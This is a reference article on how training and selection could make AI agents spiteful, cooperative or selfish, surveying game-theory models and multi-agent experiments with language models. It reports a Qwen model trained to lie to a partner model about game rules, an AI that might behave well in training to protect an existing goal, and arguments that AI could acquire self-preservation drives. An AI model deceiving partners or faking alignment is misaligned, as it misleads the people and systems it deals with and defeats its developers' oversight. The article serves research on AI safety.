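Some developers train a league of agents that includes exploiters, which are trained only to find and exploit the main agent's weaknesses. DeepMind used such a league for AlphaStar, its system for the video game StarCraft II. In a zero-sum game, this makes the main agent harder to beat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an exploiter rewarded for lowering the main agent's payoff would always defect. The main agent would learn not to cooperate unconditionally, though it could still cooperate with partners that cooperate in return. This training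 rewards the exploiter for spite, so it matters whether the developer discards it or reuses its parameters in other agents.

### Four routes to spite

A report by Macé and colleagues for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways training could make an AI spiteful. The center researches how to prevent the worst outcomes from advanced AI.

One pressure is the commitment effect, in which others are more likely to give in to an agent they believe will accept heavy losses in a conflict. Another is selection on relative success, under which agents that want to harm their rivals tend to score well.

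The remaining two need no competition during training. An AI trained to imitate people, or trained on their judgements of its behaviour, may pick up their spite, such as a tendency to retaliate even when it does them no good. An AI may also learn something useful and apply it too widely. Suppose agents in training cooperate because each threatens to punish any defection forever. If nobody defects, nobody carries out the threat, so training never penalizes its harshness. After training, a single misunderstanding could set off the full punishment.

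Macé and colleagues propose that developers reward agents partly for helping others, search for situations that provoke conflict and penalize spiteful behaviour in those situations, and select agents on absolute rather than relative performance. The models above support the last change most directly, because it removes the reward for a rival's loss. But it makes no difference in a zero-sum game, where an agent can gain only what its opponent loses.

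They therefore also suggest replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, except in safety methods that depend on opposition, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. Developers could also remove tasks in which agents' actions are strategic substitutes, filter the data that AI systems imitate, and instruct the people who provide demonstrations. Removing every task with strategic substitutes would have a serious drawback, because it would exclude the two-firm market along with the shared kitchen and other tasks where one agent's work reduces the need for another's.

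The proposals have several difficulties, most of which Macé and colleagues raise. Agents sometimes should punish uncooperative behaviour, so developers need to distinguish justified punishment from spite. The changes must not make the AI much less capable, or developers won't adopt them. The changes might also backfire, because an AI that shares human values may get worse deals from other agents that think it is less willing to fight. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because the other agents may not know how spiteful the AI is or may have already committed themselves.

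A deeper problem is that these measures matter most when developers have failed to give an AI the goals they intended, and in that case developers may also be unable to influence its goals in this respect. An AI that understood its training could behave well to protect a goal it already had, and changing its rewards might then not change that goal. Macé and colleagues say they would give up on the approach if, for example, research showed that an AI's early motivations have no predictable effect on its final goals. They are not confident that it will work, but continue to study it partly because some of the changes may require few resources.

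*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* listed questions that remained largely unanswered, including whether relative rewards make agents more prone to conflict than absolute rewards.

### How far the analogy with evolution holds

Selection in a population and learning within one agent are different processes, but for a simple kind of learning they follow the same equation. The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved this in 1997. In their model an agent chooses each action with some probability and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. It then raises the probability of the action it took, by more if the payoff was high, and lowers the others in proportion. On average, the probability p of an action changes at each step by

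δ × p × (payoff of the action − average payoff),

where δ sets the size of the steps. This is the replicator equation, with the probability of an action in place of a type's share of the population. For example, suppose an agent and its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma both cooperate half the time. Dividing the payoffs by 5 to keep them between 0 and 1, cooperating earns 0.3 on average and defecting 0.6. With δ at 0.1, the probability of cooperating falls by 0.0075 per step. If the steps are small enough, the agent's learning stays close to the replicator equation's path for any fixed length of time, though the two can end up in different places in the long run.

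Trained networks don't learn exactly as the replicator equation describes. In the simplest version of policy-gradient learning, the family of methods most used in self-play, an agent with two actions changes its behaviour in the same direction as the equation predicts but at a different speed. Under the replicator equation, an action taken 1% of the time gains about 25 times more slowly than one taken half the time, given the same payoff advantage. Under policy-gradient learning, it gains about 640 times more slowly. Behaviour that is rare at the start may therefore stay rare for a long time even when it has a higher payoff. A network also shares its parameters across situations, so what it learns in one game changes its behaviour in others, which the equation leaves out.

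The equation also describes competition among an agent's actions, whereas the indirect evolutionary models describe competition among preferences. Börgers and Sarin's result supports using evolutionary theory to predict what agents learn to do, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning selects among preferences.

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection also acts on whole AI systems, as companies copy some and abandon others. In his account, natural selection requires only that systems vary, pass on their traits and differ in success, so it would give AI systems the drives of evolved creatures, such as self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources.

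Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets a minimal definition of natural selection, but compare it to domestication. Just as breeders can choose docile animals to reproduce, people with foresight decide which AI systems to copy, and they may prefer obedient and unaggressive ones even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition between companies need not favour selfish AI. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

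Training is comparable to domestication when people can see the trait they are selecting, as a breeder can when a dog bites. But a developer who has a program rank thousands of agents by score chooses the scoring rule rather than the individual agents, and a rule based on relative success can favour spite without anyone intending it. Developers can guard against this only if they anticipate it or test for it.

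Natural selection alone isn't enough to support Hendrycks's argument for selfishness in AI systems. Even without human supervision, systems that mostly dealt with their own copies could evolve to cooperate with them, as the cooperators did once r exceeded 1/3. That wouldn't necessarily make them safer for people, because assortment favours cooperation only among the copies.

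## What has emerged when agents were trained together?

The theory predicts which preferences have the highest fitness, but experiments with trained agents mostly record behaviour. An agent that defects after training may want a high payoff for itself, or it may have learned only that defecting scores better in this game. These explanations predict different behaviour in a new game. The most useful experiments therefore let researchers read the agents' preferences directly or test the agents in a game they weren't trained on.

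### Rewards that evolved

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, came close to running the indirect evolutionary approach on a computer. Each of their 50 agents learned from the sum of two rewards, one for the apples it collected and one from its own small neural network. This reward network's input was a running total of what each of the five players in the game had recently earned, so an agent could come to find other players' apples rewarding or unpleasant. The agents learned how to behave over many games, and those that collected more apples passed on their reward networks with small random changes.

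The agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only while somebody cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a group that picks them all has none later.

Without reward networks, the agents got no apples in Cleanup and about 400 between them in Harvest, which is what a group gets by picking as fast as it can. Giving each agent its own reward network and matching agents at random changed nothing in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. This fits the theory, because the agents couldn't see each other's reward networks, and random matching then favours self-interest.

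Wang and colleagues then matched agents with others that had recently been about as cooperative, and total rewards became very high. But agents matched this way without reward networks did no better than before, probably because each was still learning to collect apples only for itself.

Total rewards were just as high under random matching when all five players in a game used the same reward network. That network spread according to the group's total reward, while the rest of each agent still spread according to how many apples it collected itself. Selecting reward networks for the group's success resembles training on summed rewards, so it is less surprising that they became altruistic.

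The reward networks were small enough to inspect. In Cleanup, one of the two final weights had shrunk almost to zero, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a simple preference for others to do well. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. The researchers suggest that agents in this game needed a more complicated preference to keep others from taking too many apples. An agent rewarded whenever others eat would have no reason to stop them from taking every apple. The evolved preferences seem specific to each game, though the researchers did not test a network from one game in the other. The reward networks clearly changed, but the agents they trained may have learned to clean the river without caring whether others got apples.

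Agents can also come to prefer things other than fitness because fitness is hard to learn from. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. A game's result comes only after five minutes and thousands of actions, and an agent that learned from it alone made no progress. Each agent therefore had its own reward weights for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Weaker agents copied the behaviour and weights of stronger ones, with random changes.

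Early in training, the agents put a large weight on picking up the other team's flag. This weight later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag both doubled. Late in training, the agents defended their own base more.

In the evolutionary models, preferences for things other than fitness spread because others react to them or because those who share them tend to meet each other. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag, such preferences spread because they gave the agents quicker feedback. An opponent's setback always helps a team in this game, so a reward for tagging opponents doesn't show whether the agents would act out of spite, harming others when it didn't help them win. The researchers also tested the agents on maps they had never seen and with human teammates, and the agents played better than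 strong human players, but every test was still a game of Capture the Flag.

### Preferences as a training aid

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, assigned preferences at random instead of evolving them. In each training episode, agents shared a random portion of their rewards with each other, and each agent saw only a noisy estimate of how much was shared.

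One of the games was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent scored 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 4 and the cooperator lost 2. An agent that shares equally with its partner should always cooperate, since cooperating even with a defector raises their average score from 0 to 1, while an agent that shares nothing gains by defecting in any single round. Agents couldn't be sure how much their partner cared about them, so they had to judge by its actions.

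Baker then switched off the reward sharing and told the agents. They cooperated with each other, but defected much more against a program that always defects than against one that always cooperates. Agents trained in the ordinary way ended up always defecting. Uncertainty about the sharing mattered a great deal, since reciprocity never emerged when partners shared rewards equally and knew it. Reciprocity also depended on training against past versions of the agents.

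These agents had information showing that they no longer shared any reward, so their cooperation is not evidence that they cared about their partners. Even a selfish agent does well in a long game by cooperating with a partner that reciprocates. The random preferences seem to have helped the agents find this behaviour, which persisted after those preferences were removed.

Cooperation could also harm outsiders. In a survival game with enough food for two of three agents, two agents formed a coalition and mostly kept the third away from the food. A single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Baker tested the agents in the games they had trained on, so we don't know whether reciprocity learned in one game would carry over to another.

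Wang and colleagues' agents could see exactly what other players earned, which real agents often cannot. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed this requirement in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies this model to what another agent sees and does to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. The researchers combined these estimates with several preferences, including plain benevolence and a dislike of unequal outcomes.

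In Cleanup, agents that disliked inequality collected more in total when they couldn't see the true rewards than when they could, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In Harvest, seeing the true rewards led to the highest total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent. The method works best when all agents want the same things, because each judges another's situation by its own tastes. Mohamed and colleagues chose the preferences themselves, so their experiment doesn't show whether selection would favour those preferences.

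### Learners that displace selfish ones

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, let two kinds of simulated learner compete. Both play a repeated game and regularly compare their strategy with a slightly altered version. A selfish learner adopts the altered version if doing so increases its own payoff. The other kind usually adopts changes that increase the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when one player is well ahead.

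In the main example, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 2. When two selfish learners started from random strategies, about 6% of pairs ended up cooperating, and most ended in mutual defection. When just one of the two learners weighed fairness and total payoff, most pairs cooperated.

Suppose both players start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the fair-minded learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate some of the time. Its partner gains nothing by cooperating until the learner's behaviour depends on what the partner does. Suppose the learner cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and 10% of the time after its partner defects. A partner that always defects earns 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per round. One that always cooperates earns 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, so a selfish partner learns to cooperate. The fair-minded learner then earns more than its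 partner, 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and closes the gap by cooperating more, until both earn 1.

This resembles the commitment effect, although neither player sees the other's preferences. The selfish partner responds only to the fair-minded learner's behaviour. It needs time to learn, and the fair-minded learner loses 0.1 per round in the meantime.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two learning rules spread according to the payoffs earned by the learners using them. When they counted payoffs after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won. After more than about 60, the fair-minded rule took over even if only one learner in a thousand used it at the start. Between these points, neither rule could spread if the other was already common.

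Learners needed to aim for both a high total payoff and fairness. Against a selfish partner, a learner that aimed only for a high total tended to cooperate unconditionally and was exploited, while one that aimed only for fairness often settled for equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with self-interest worked about as badly as self-interest alone.

Selfish learning could still survive in games where selfish pairs already reach the highest total payoff but divide it unequally. A fairer division doesn't raise the average payoff, so selection doesn't favour it.

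These simulations give direct evidence about selection on preferences, because each learner's aims are written into its rule. McAvoy and colleagues also tested the idea across several games. However, the main contest compared only two rules, and a third might have beaten both. The strategies were also very simple, each consisting of a few probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

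The winning rule need not fit a single consistent utility function. Suppose one strategy gives the two players a total payoff of 4, split very unequally, and another gives them a total of 3, split equally. The learner may switch from the first to the second for fairness, then switch back to raise the total.

McAvoy and colleagues also analyzed data from people who played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing that their opponents were computer programs. Against both a generous program and an extortionate one, people would have earned the most by always cooperating. About 31% of their initial choices were cooperative. By the end, they cooperated 85% of the time against the generous program but only 33% of the time against the extortionate one, which would have earned far more than them if they had cooperated. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer,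 so their concern for fairness seems to depend on whom they think they are facing.

### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Unlike these small networks, language models have learned from human writing, and their developers have usually trained them to be helpful, so they might cooperate from the start. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this cooperation survives when models train against copies of themselves for their own reward.

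The experiments used small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and three games, each lasting ten rounds. The first game was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used throughout this reference, but with the actions renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. In the third, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a secret rock-paper-scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then each states how many coins it wants.

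If both players in Trust-and-Split demand all the coins, they get five each. Those five are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If they always give all ten coins to the player who values them more, they average 50 over many rounds.

Every model family ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all models started out more cooperative, then drifted towards defection. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before falling back, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. This is what the previous section's calculation for gradient self-play predicts.

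In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins. When Piche and colleagues instead trained a Qwen model against a fixed copy of the larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, the Qwen model began to lie. For example, when it had scissors and its partner had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Qwen was trained for its own reward in both cases, but lying increased that reward only when its partner acted on what it was told.

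It is therefore hard to tell which preferences the models learned. A model that demands all the coins may value its own payoff, or it may only have a habit of demanding the maximum in this game. Training a model on the Prisoner's Dilemma and then testing how it divides coins could separate these explanations. Piche and colleagues trained separate agents for each game and didn't report such a test.

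### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues' remedy comes from opponent shaping. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, LOLA, in 2018. It estimates how an agent's partner will change after its next learning step and looks for the behaviour that would earn the most against the changed partner. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. But LOLA is impractical for a language model because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters.

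Advantage Alignment, a later method that Piche and colleagues adapted, needs much less computation. It uses a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better things went after an action than the agent could have expected. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage in round t, written A₁(t), with

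A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …].

A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, which shows whether the action turned out well for the partner. The bracket adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most, so it shows how well the agent has been doing. γ, slightly below 1, sets how quickly older rounds lose weight, and β sets the strength of the whole added term.

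The values used for the Prisoner's Dilemma were β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's last two advantages were +1 and then +2, the bracket is 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.61, so the partner's advantage gets a weight of 0.45 × 2.61, or about 1.2. If cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +4 for the partner, the action scores about +3.7, and the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If the last two advantages were −1 and then −2 instead, the weight is about −1.2 and the same action scores about −5.7, so the agent becomes less likely to cooperate.

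The agent is thus trained as if it were altruistic after things have gone well for it and spiteful after they have gone badly. This works because the partner is also learning, and if good results for the partner tend to follow good results for the agent, the partner learns to treat the agent well. If β is set too high, agents can raise their score by doing badly themselves, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

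Piche and colleagues trained Qwen agents this way and also had them play half of their games against earlier versions of themselves. The table shows average payoffs per round, with the first-named agent's payoff first. In Split No-Comm, the greedy and cooperative agents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents learned from their own rewards and the cooperative agents learned from summed rewards.

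| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperative, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperative | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment agents lost only slightly to greedy agents, and they did much better playing each other than greedy agents did playing each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they averaged 2.96 with each other, close to the maximum of 3 for mutual cooperation. Without the term that Advantage Alignment adds, every run ended in greedy play.

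As a harder test, Piche and colleagues checked whether other agents could learn to exploit the Advantage Alignment agents. They froze those agents and trained new ones against them in Trust-and-Split to maximize only the new agents' own reward. The new agents learned to cooperate. When new agents were trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, they gained a growing lead over it after about 50 steps. This is only one way of searching for weaknesses, and a more capable opponent might find others.

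The method also failed in two of the eight runs in each splitting game, where the agents ended up playing greedily. The table includes these runs, so it understates how well the method does when it works and may overstate how exploitative it is. If the agents in the failed runs treated cooperative partners as ordinary greedy agents do, those runs account for all of the method's lead over cooperative agents in Trust-and-Split and more than half of it in Split No-Comm.

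It is unclear whether the successful agents care about their partners. They punish greed and return to cooperation when the partner does, but a selfish agent could do the same because that earns it more reward in the long run. Piche and colleagues did not test whether an agent that learned to reciprocate in one game would do so in another. They tried the method on another model, Olmo 3, in Trust-and-Split with the same settings, but all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

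### Generations of language models

Selection can also act on a language model's instructions while its parameters stay the same. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied this with groups of 12 agents, all running on the same model. In each round of the donor game, one agent in a pair decides how much of its resources to give up, and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet more than once, so an agent can benefit from giving only through its reputation. Donors can see what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds.

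Each agent starts by writing a strategy for ending up with as much as possible. After 12 rounds, the richest six survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own, and the game starts again. This continues for ten generations.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models from 2024. Cooperation rose in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first generation in those runs gave away between 50% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. GPT-4o agents became less generous in every run, and results for Gemini 1.5 Flash varied.

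In another version, agents could give up some of their own resources to make their partner lose twice as much. Claude agents almost never did this and became richer, while Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became poorer. Punishing did little to improve an agent's chance of being selected, since each punishment hurt only one of its eleven rivals.

All these agents had the same stated goal, so the experiment shows changes in strategy rather than in preferences. Selection may not have caused these changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were less generous. So cooperation might have risen or fallen even if survivors had been chosen at random, because of how each model rewrites the strategies it reads.

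*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a different experiment that included the missing comparison. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, differing only in their instructions, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. In one market, agents paid heavy fines for wrong answers. In another, they paid for every token (a small unit of text) they wrote. Reworded copies of the most profitable agents' instructions replaced those of bankrupt agents. In the comparison group, the researchers removed and copied agents at random.

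When errors were costly, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the comparison group it rose about half as much, from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the comparison group's rise could be due to chance. But without that group, a researcher might have credited selection with the whole change in the market where errors were costly.

When agents were penalised for writing more text, accuracy fell to 10%, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less, so selection for shorter text reduced accuracy too, without any agent knowing how it was rewarded. The agents didn't play against each other, so we can't infer from Pilgrim and colleagues' result whether competition favours altruism or spite. But a preference could spread in the same way if it happens to accompany a trait that training rewards.

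Later studies of cooperation have used newer models and varied the design. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) added public gossip to a donation game in which no pair meets twice, which gives self-interested agents another way to build a reputation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated an earlier benchmark with four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Populations of 12 agents played these strategies. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and the process continued until one attitude took over.

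If selection had no effect, each attitude would take over in a fraction of runs equal to its starting share of the agents. When a third of the agents started out aggressive, aggression took over in at most 27% of runs for any model and prompt style, and often in only 2%. The neutral strategies were also mostly cooperative, so counting only the wins of the "cooperative" attitude understates how well cooperation did.

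This advantage was fragile. When two thirds of the agents were aggressive and 10% of moves went wrong at random, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs, roughly in line with its starting share. Asking the models to criticise and improve their strategies also usually helped the aggressive strategies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an aggressive majority but no errors, aggression took over in 12% of runs before this step and 59% after it.

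The researchers assigned the attitudes, so these results show which strategies succeed, not which attitude a model would develop by itself. The results also depend on the game. GPT-4o agents became less generous in the donor game, but in the original benchmark, the cooperative strategies that GPT-4o wrote took over in 53% of runs and its aggressive ones in 14%. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, the benchmark's creators later found that newer models led to worse outcomes in populations of hundreds of agents that learn from each other. Population size or the way strategies spread might explain the difference.

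## Can selection favour inconsistent preferences?

Most of the models so far gave every agent an expected utility function, so selection could change what the agents wanted but could not make them incoherent. In models without this assumption, preferences that violate an axiom of expected utility theory sometimes do better than any that satisfy it. This can happen when agents can see each other randomize, when the same chance events affect a whole lineage, when the options available now carry information about the future, and when an agent's thinking is noisy.

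A common reply is that the agent only looks inconsistent because we have described its options too narrowly. This explains some of these cases well and others poorly.

### An agent that likes to randomize

Dekel and colleagues required every agent to maximize expected utility. To find out what this requirement excludes, von Widekind (2005), in *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, kept their case of fully visible preferences but relaxed only the independence axiom. Agents still had to rank all gambles completely, transitively and continuously.

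One of the examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a larger reward for exploiting a cooperator. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator earns 10 and the cooperator earns nothing. Two cooperators earn 6 between them, but a defector and a cooperator earn 10, so a pair does better if each player sometimes defects. If both cooperate with probability x, each earns on average

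3x² + 10x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 8x − 6x².

This is highest at x = 2/3, where each player earns 3⅔. Cooperating two thirds of the time is therefore efficient, and when players can see each other's preferences, only efficient behaviour can be stable.

A population of expected utility maximizers cannot keep it up. Since these agents never strictly prefer to randomize, they will mix only if they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and then they are also content to cooperate every time. Newcomers can take advantage of this. If they cooperate two thirds of the time and the residents respond by always cooperating, the newcomers earn

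2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 10 = 5⅓,

while the residents earn 3⅔ from each other. The newcomers spread. As with the secret handshake, this shows only that newcomers could displace the residents.

Von Widekind's stable residents defect against anyone who does not cooperate exactly two thirds of the time. Against a partner who does, they are indifferent among all rates of cooperation from zero to two thirds, and they like higher rates less. A newcomer that provokes them into defecting earns at most 1. A newcomer that cooperates exactly two thirds of the time earns at most 3⅔, because the residents never cooperate more often than that. The residents' preferences violate independence, which requires an agent that is indifferent between always defecting and a mixture of defecting and cooperating to value always cooperating equally too. The residents like always cooperating less.

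An agent that strictly prefers the mixture can also be stable. Suppose each resident wants to cooperate at the same rate as its partner. If a newcomer cooperates at rate x, the resident matches it, and both earn 1 + 8x − 6x², which peaks at 3⅔ when x = ⅔. Against a partner that cooperates two thirds of the time, this resident would rather do the same than always cooperate or always defect, a preference no expected utility maximizer could have.

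Von Widekind proved that in every game with two actions and the same payoffs for both players, any efficient strategy leads to a stable outcome, even if the strategy is a mixture. At least one stable outcome therefore always exists. Under expected utility, almost no such game has a stable outcome if its efficient strategy is a mixture. The exceptions are games where indifference does no harm. For example, suppose two foragers earn 2 each if they search different patches and nothing if they search the same one, and neither can know where the other will go. Both do best by choosing at random. A forager whose partner chooses at random earns 1 on average wherever it goes, and so does the partner, so newcomers cannot gain from the residents' indifference.

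Breaking independence gives an agent no advantage when the efficient strategy is a single action, as in the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used in earlier sections. Any advantage also depends on residents being able to tell a partner that cooperates two thirds of the time from one that does so 70% of the time, which nobody can do from a single encounter. If preferences are hidden, von Widekind expects agents that maximize fitness to do best, as in the earlier models.

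The model also leaves out agents that dislike randomizing. Two such agents of the same type may have no equilibrium in which they behave alike, in which case the model does not define their payoffs. This excludes some well-known theories of human choice, including versions in which people avoid risk because they give extra weight to bad outcomes. The result therefore shows that selection can favour some violations of independence, but not that it favours the violations people typically show.

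### Luck that a whole lineage shares

Selection can favour preferences that violate expected utility even when agents don't interact. In *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-expected Utility* (1996), the economist Arthur Robson distinguished risks that each individual faces separately from risks that strike everyone at once, such as a drought.

Suppose an animal can choose between a safe option that leaves it with 1.5 offspring on average and a lottery. The lottery has even odds of producing either 4 offspring or an average of 0.5, so its overall average is 2.25, higher than the safe option's.

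If each member of a lineage draws separately, about half succeed in every generation, and a large lineage grows by a factor of about 2.25 per generation. If the whole lineage shares one draw, it quadruples in good generations and halves in bad ones. One good and one bad generation together multiply it by 4 × 0.5 = 2, an average factor of √2, or about 1.41, per generation. The safe lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation, so it overtakes the lineage that shares a draw.

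| What members of the lineage do | Growth if the draw is good | Growth if the draw is bad | Typical growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take the safe option | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| All take the lottery, with one shared draw | 4.00 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 45% take the lottery, with one shared draw | 2.63 | 1.05 | 1.66 |
| All take the lottery, with separate draws | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The average size of the lineage that shares one draw still grows by a factor of 2.25 per generation, but a few extremely lucky histories account for most of that average. The chance that this lineage is larger than the safe one falls from 38% after 10 generations to 4% after 1,000.

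In both versions of the lottery, the animal has an even chance of 4 offspring or 0.5. Any utility function that depends only on the animal's own offspring must therefore rate them equally, yet selection favours one version over the safe option and the safe option over the other version.

The third row of the table shows a violation of independence. When the draw is shared, a lineage grows fastest if each member takes the lottery with probability 45%. The lineage then still does well in good generations and no longer shrinks in bad ones. A random choice between the two options therefore beats both, which is impossible under expected utility.

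As an extreme case, suppose birds nest on low or high ground. In dry years, which make up 70% of the total, only the low nests succeed, and in wet years only the high ones do. A lineage that always nests low dies out in the first wet year. The fastest-growing lineage is one whose members nest low with probability 70%. Similarly, people who have to guess an uncertain outcome often guess each possibility about as often as it occurs. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* lists this habit, called probability matching, among the best-known anomalies in human choice. With odds of 70 to 30, probability matching is right 58% of the time, while always guessing the likelier outcome is right 70% of the time. Shared luck could explain how the habit evolved, though it doesn't make the habit useful in a guessing experiment.

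The animal's preferences are coherent again if it cares about its share of the lineage instead of its number of offspring. When 45% of a lineage take the lottery, a good draw multiplies the lineage by 2.63 and a bad draw by only 1.05, so one offspring is 2.5 times as large a share after a bad draw as after a good one. Weighted this way, the lottery and the safe option are equally good. If more than 45% took the lottery, the safe option would be better, and if fewer did, the lottery would be. Animals that maximized their expected share could therefore settle at 45% taking the lottery, provided they knew what the others were doing. An animal without that information could do as well only by randomizing.

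The answer also depends on what we take selection to maximize. In *Evolution of Risk Aversion*, Levy observes that most models use either the expected number of offspring or the typical growth rate, and proposes using the probability of having descendants forever instead. This objective leads to risk aversion. Levy finds that a standard utility function, in which an agent's willingness to risk a given fraction of what it has stays the same as it gets richer, very closely approximates the resulting preferences.

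Shared luck matters so much in Robson's case because the whole lineage reproduces and dies in the same round. Suppose instead that only a random tenth of each lineage does so each round. A good draw then multiplies the lottery lineage by 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, and a bad one by 0.95. The lottery lineage typically grows by a factor of 1.11 per round, against 1.05 for the safe lineage, so it wins even though everyone shares the draw. The share of a population replaced at once probably matters for AI training too. A developer who tests all the copies of an agent under the same conditions, then replaces most of the population after one round, is selecting against shared risk. Gradient training changes a network in many small steps, so average reward should matter much more than whether the risks were shared.

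### Preferences that run in a circle

An animal that wants only to eat as much as possible can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though circular preferences seem harder to defend than a preference for randomizing. This could happen to a shore bird with plenty of time and three kinds of prey, each of which escapes after a while unless the bird has started eating it.

| Prey | Energy | Minutes needed to eat it | Minutes before it escapes |
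|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Worm | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Crab | 3 | 6 | 3 |

If the bird finds a shrimp and a worm, it should eat the shrimp first, because the worm will still be there after four minutes. It gets 3 units of energy in total. If it ate the worm first, the shrimp would escape. With a worm and a crab, it should eat the worm first and then the crab, for a total of 4 units, because the worm would escape during the six minutes the crab takes. With a shrimp and a crab, whichever it leaves will escape, so it should take the crab.

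The bird therefore picks shrimp over worm, worm over crab and crab over shrimp. A bird that ranked the three prey in a fixed order would get at least one of these choices wrong and eat less, so selection favours circular preferences here.

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) found such cycles in a more general model, in which prey appear and disappear at random and the animal maximizes its long-run rate of food gain. The result relies on the assumptions that what is available now indicates what will be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time from the others.

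McNamara and colleagues also found that adding an option can change the choice between two others. Our bird should start with the shrimp if it finds only the shrimp and the worm, but if the crab is there too, it should eat the worm and then the crab. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares this to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Renovations take different amounts of time, so whether to buy house A or house B now can depend on whether house C is for sale.

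An earlier paper, *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007), produced cycles in another way. An option can affect an animal's decision even if the animal never uses it, because it can serve as insurance against a run of bad luck. For example, a hungry animal can risk trying an unreliable feeding place if a reliable one is nearby, but might not if the only alternative is also unreliable.

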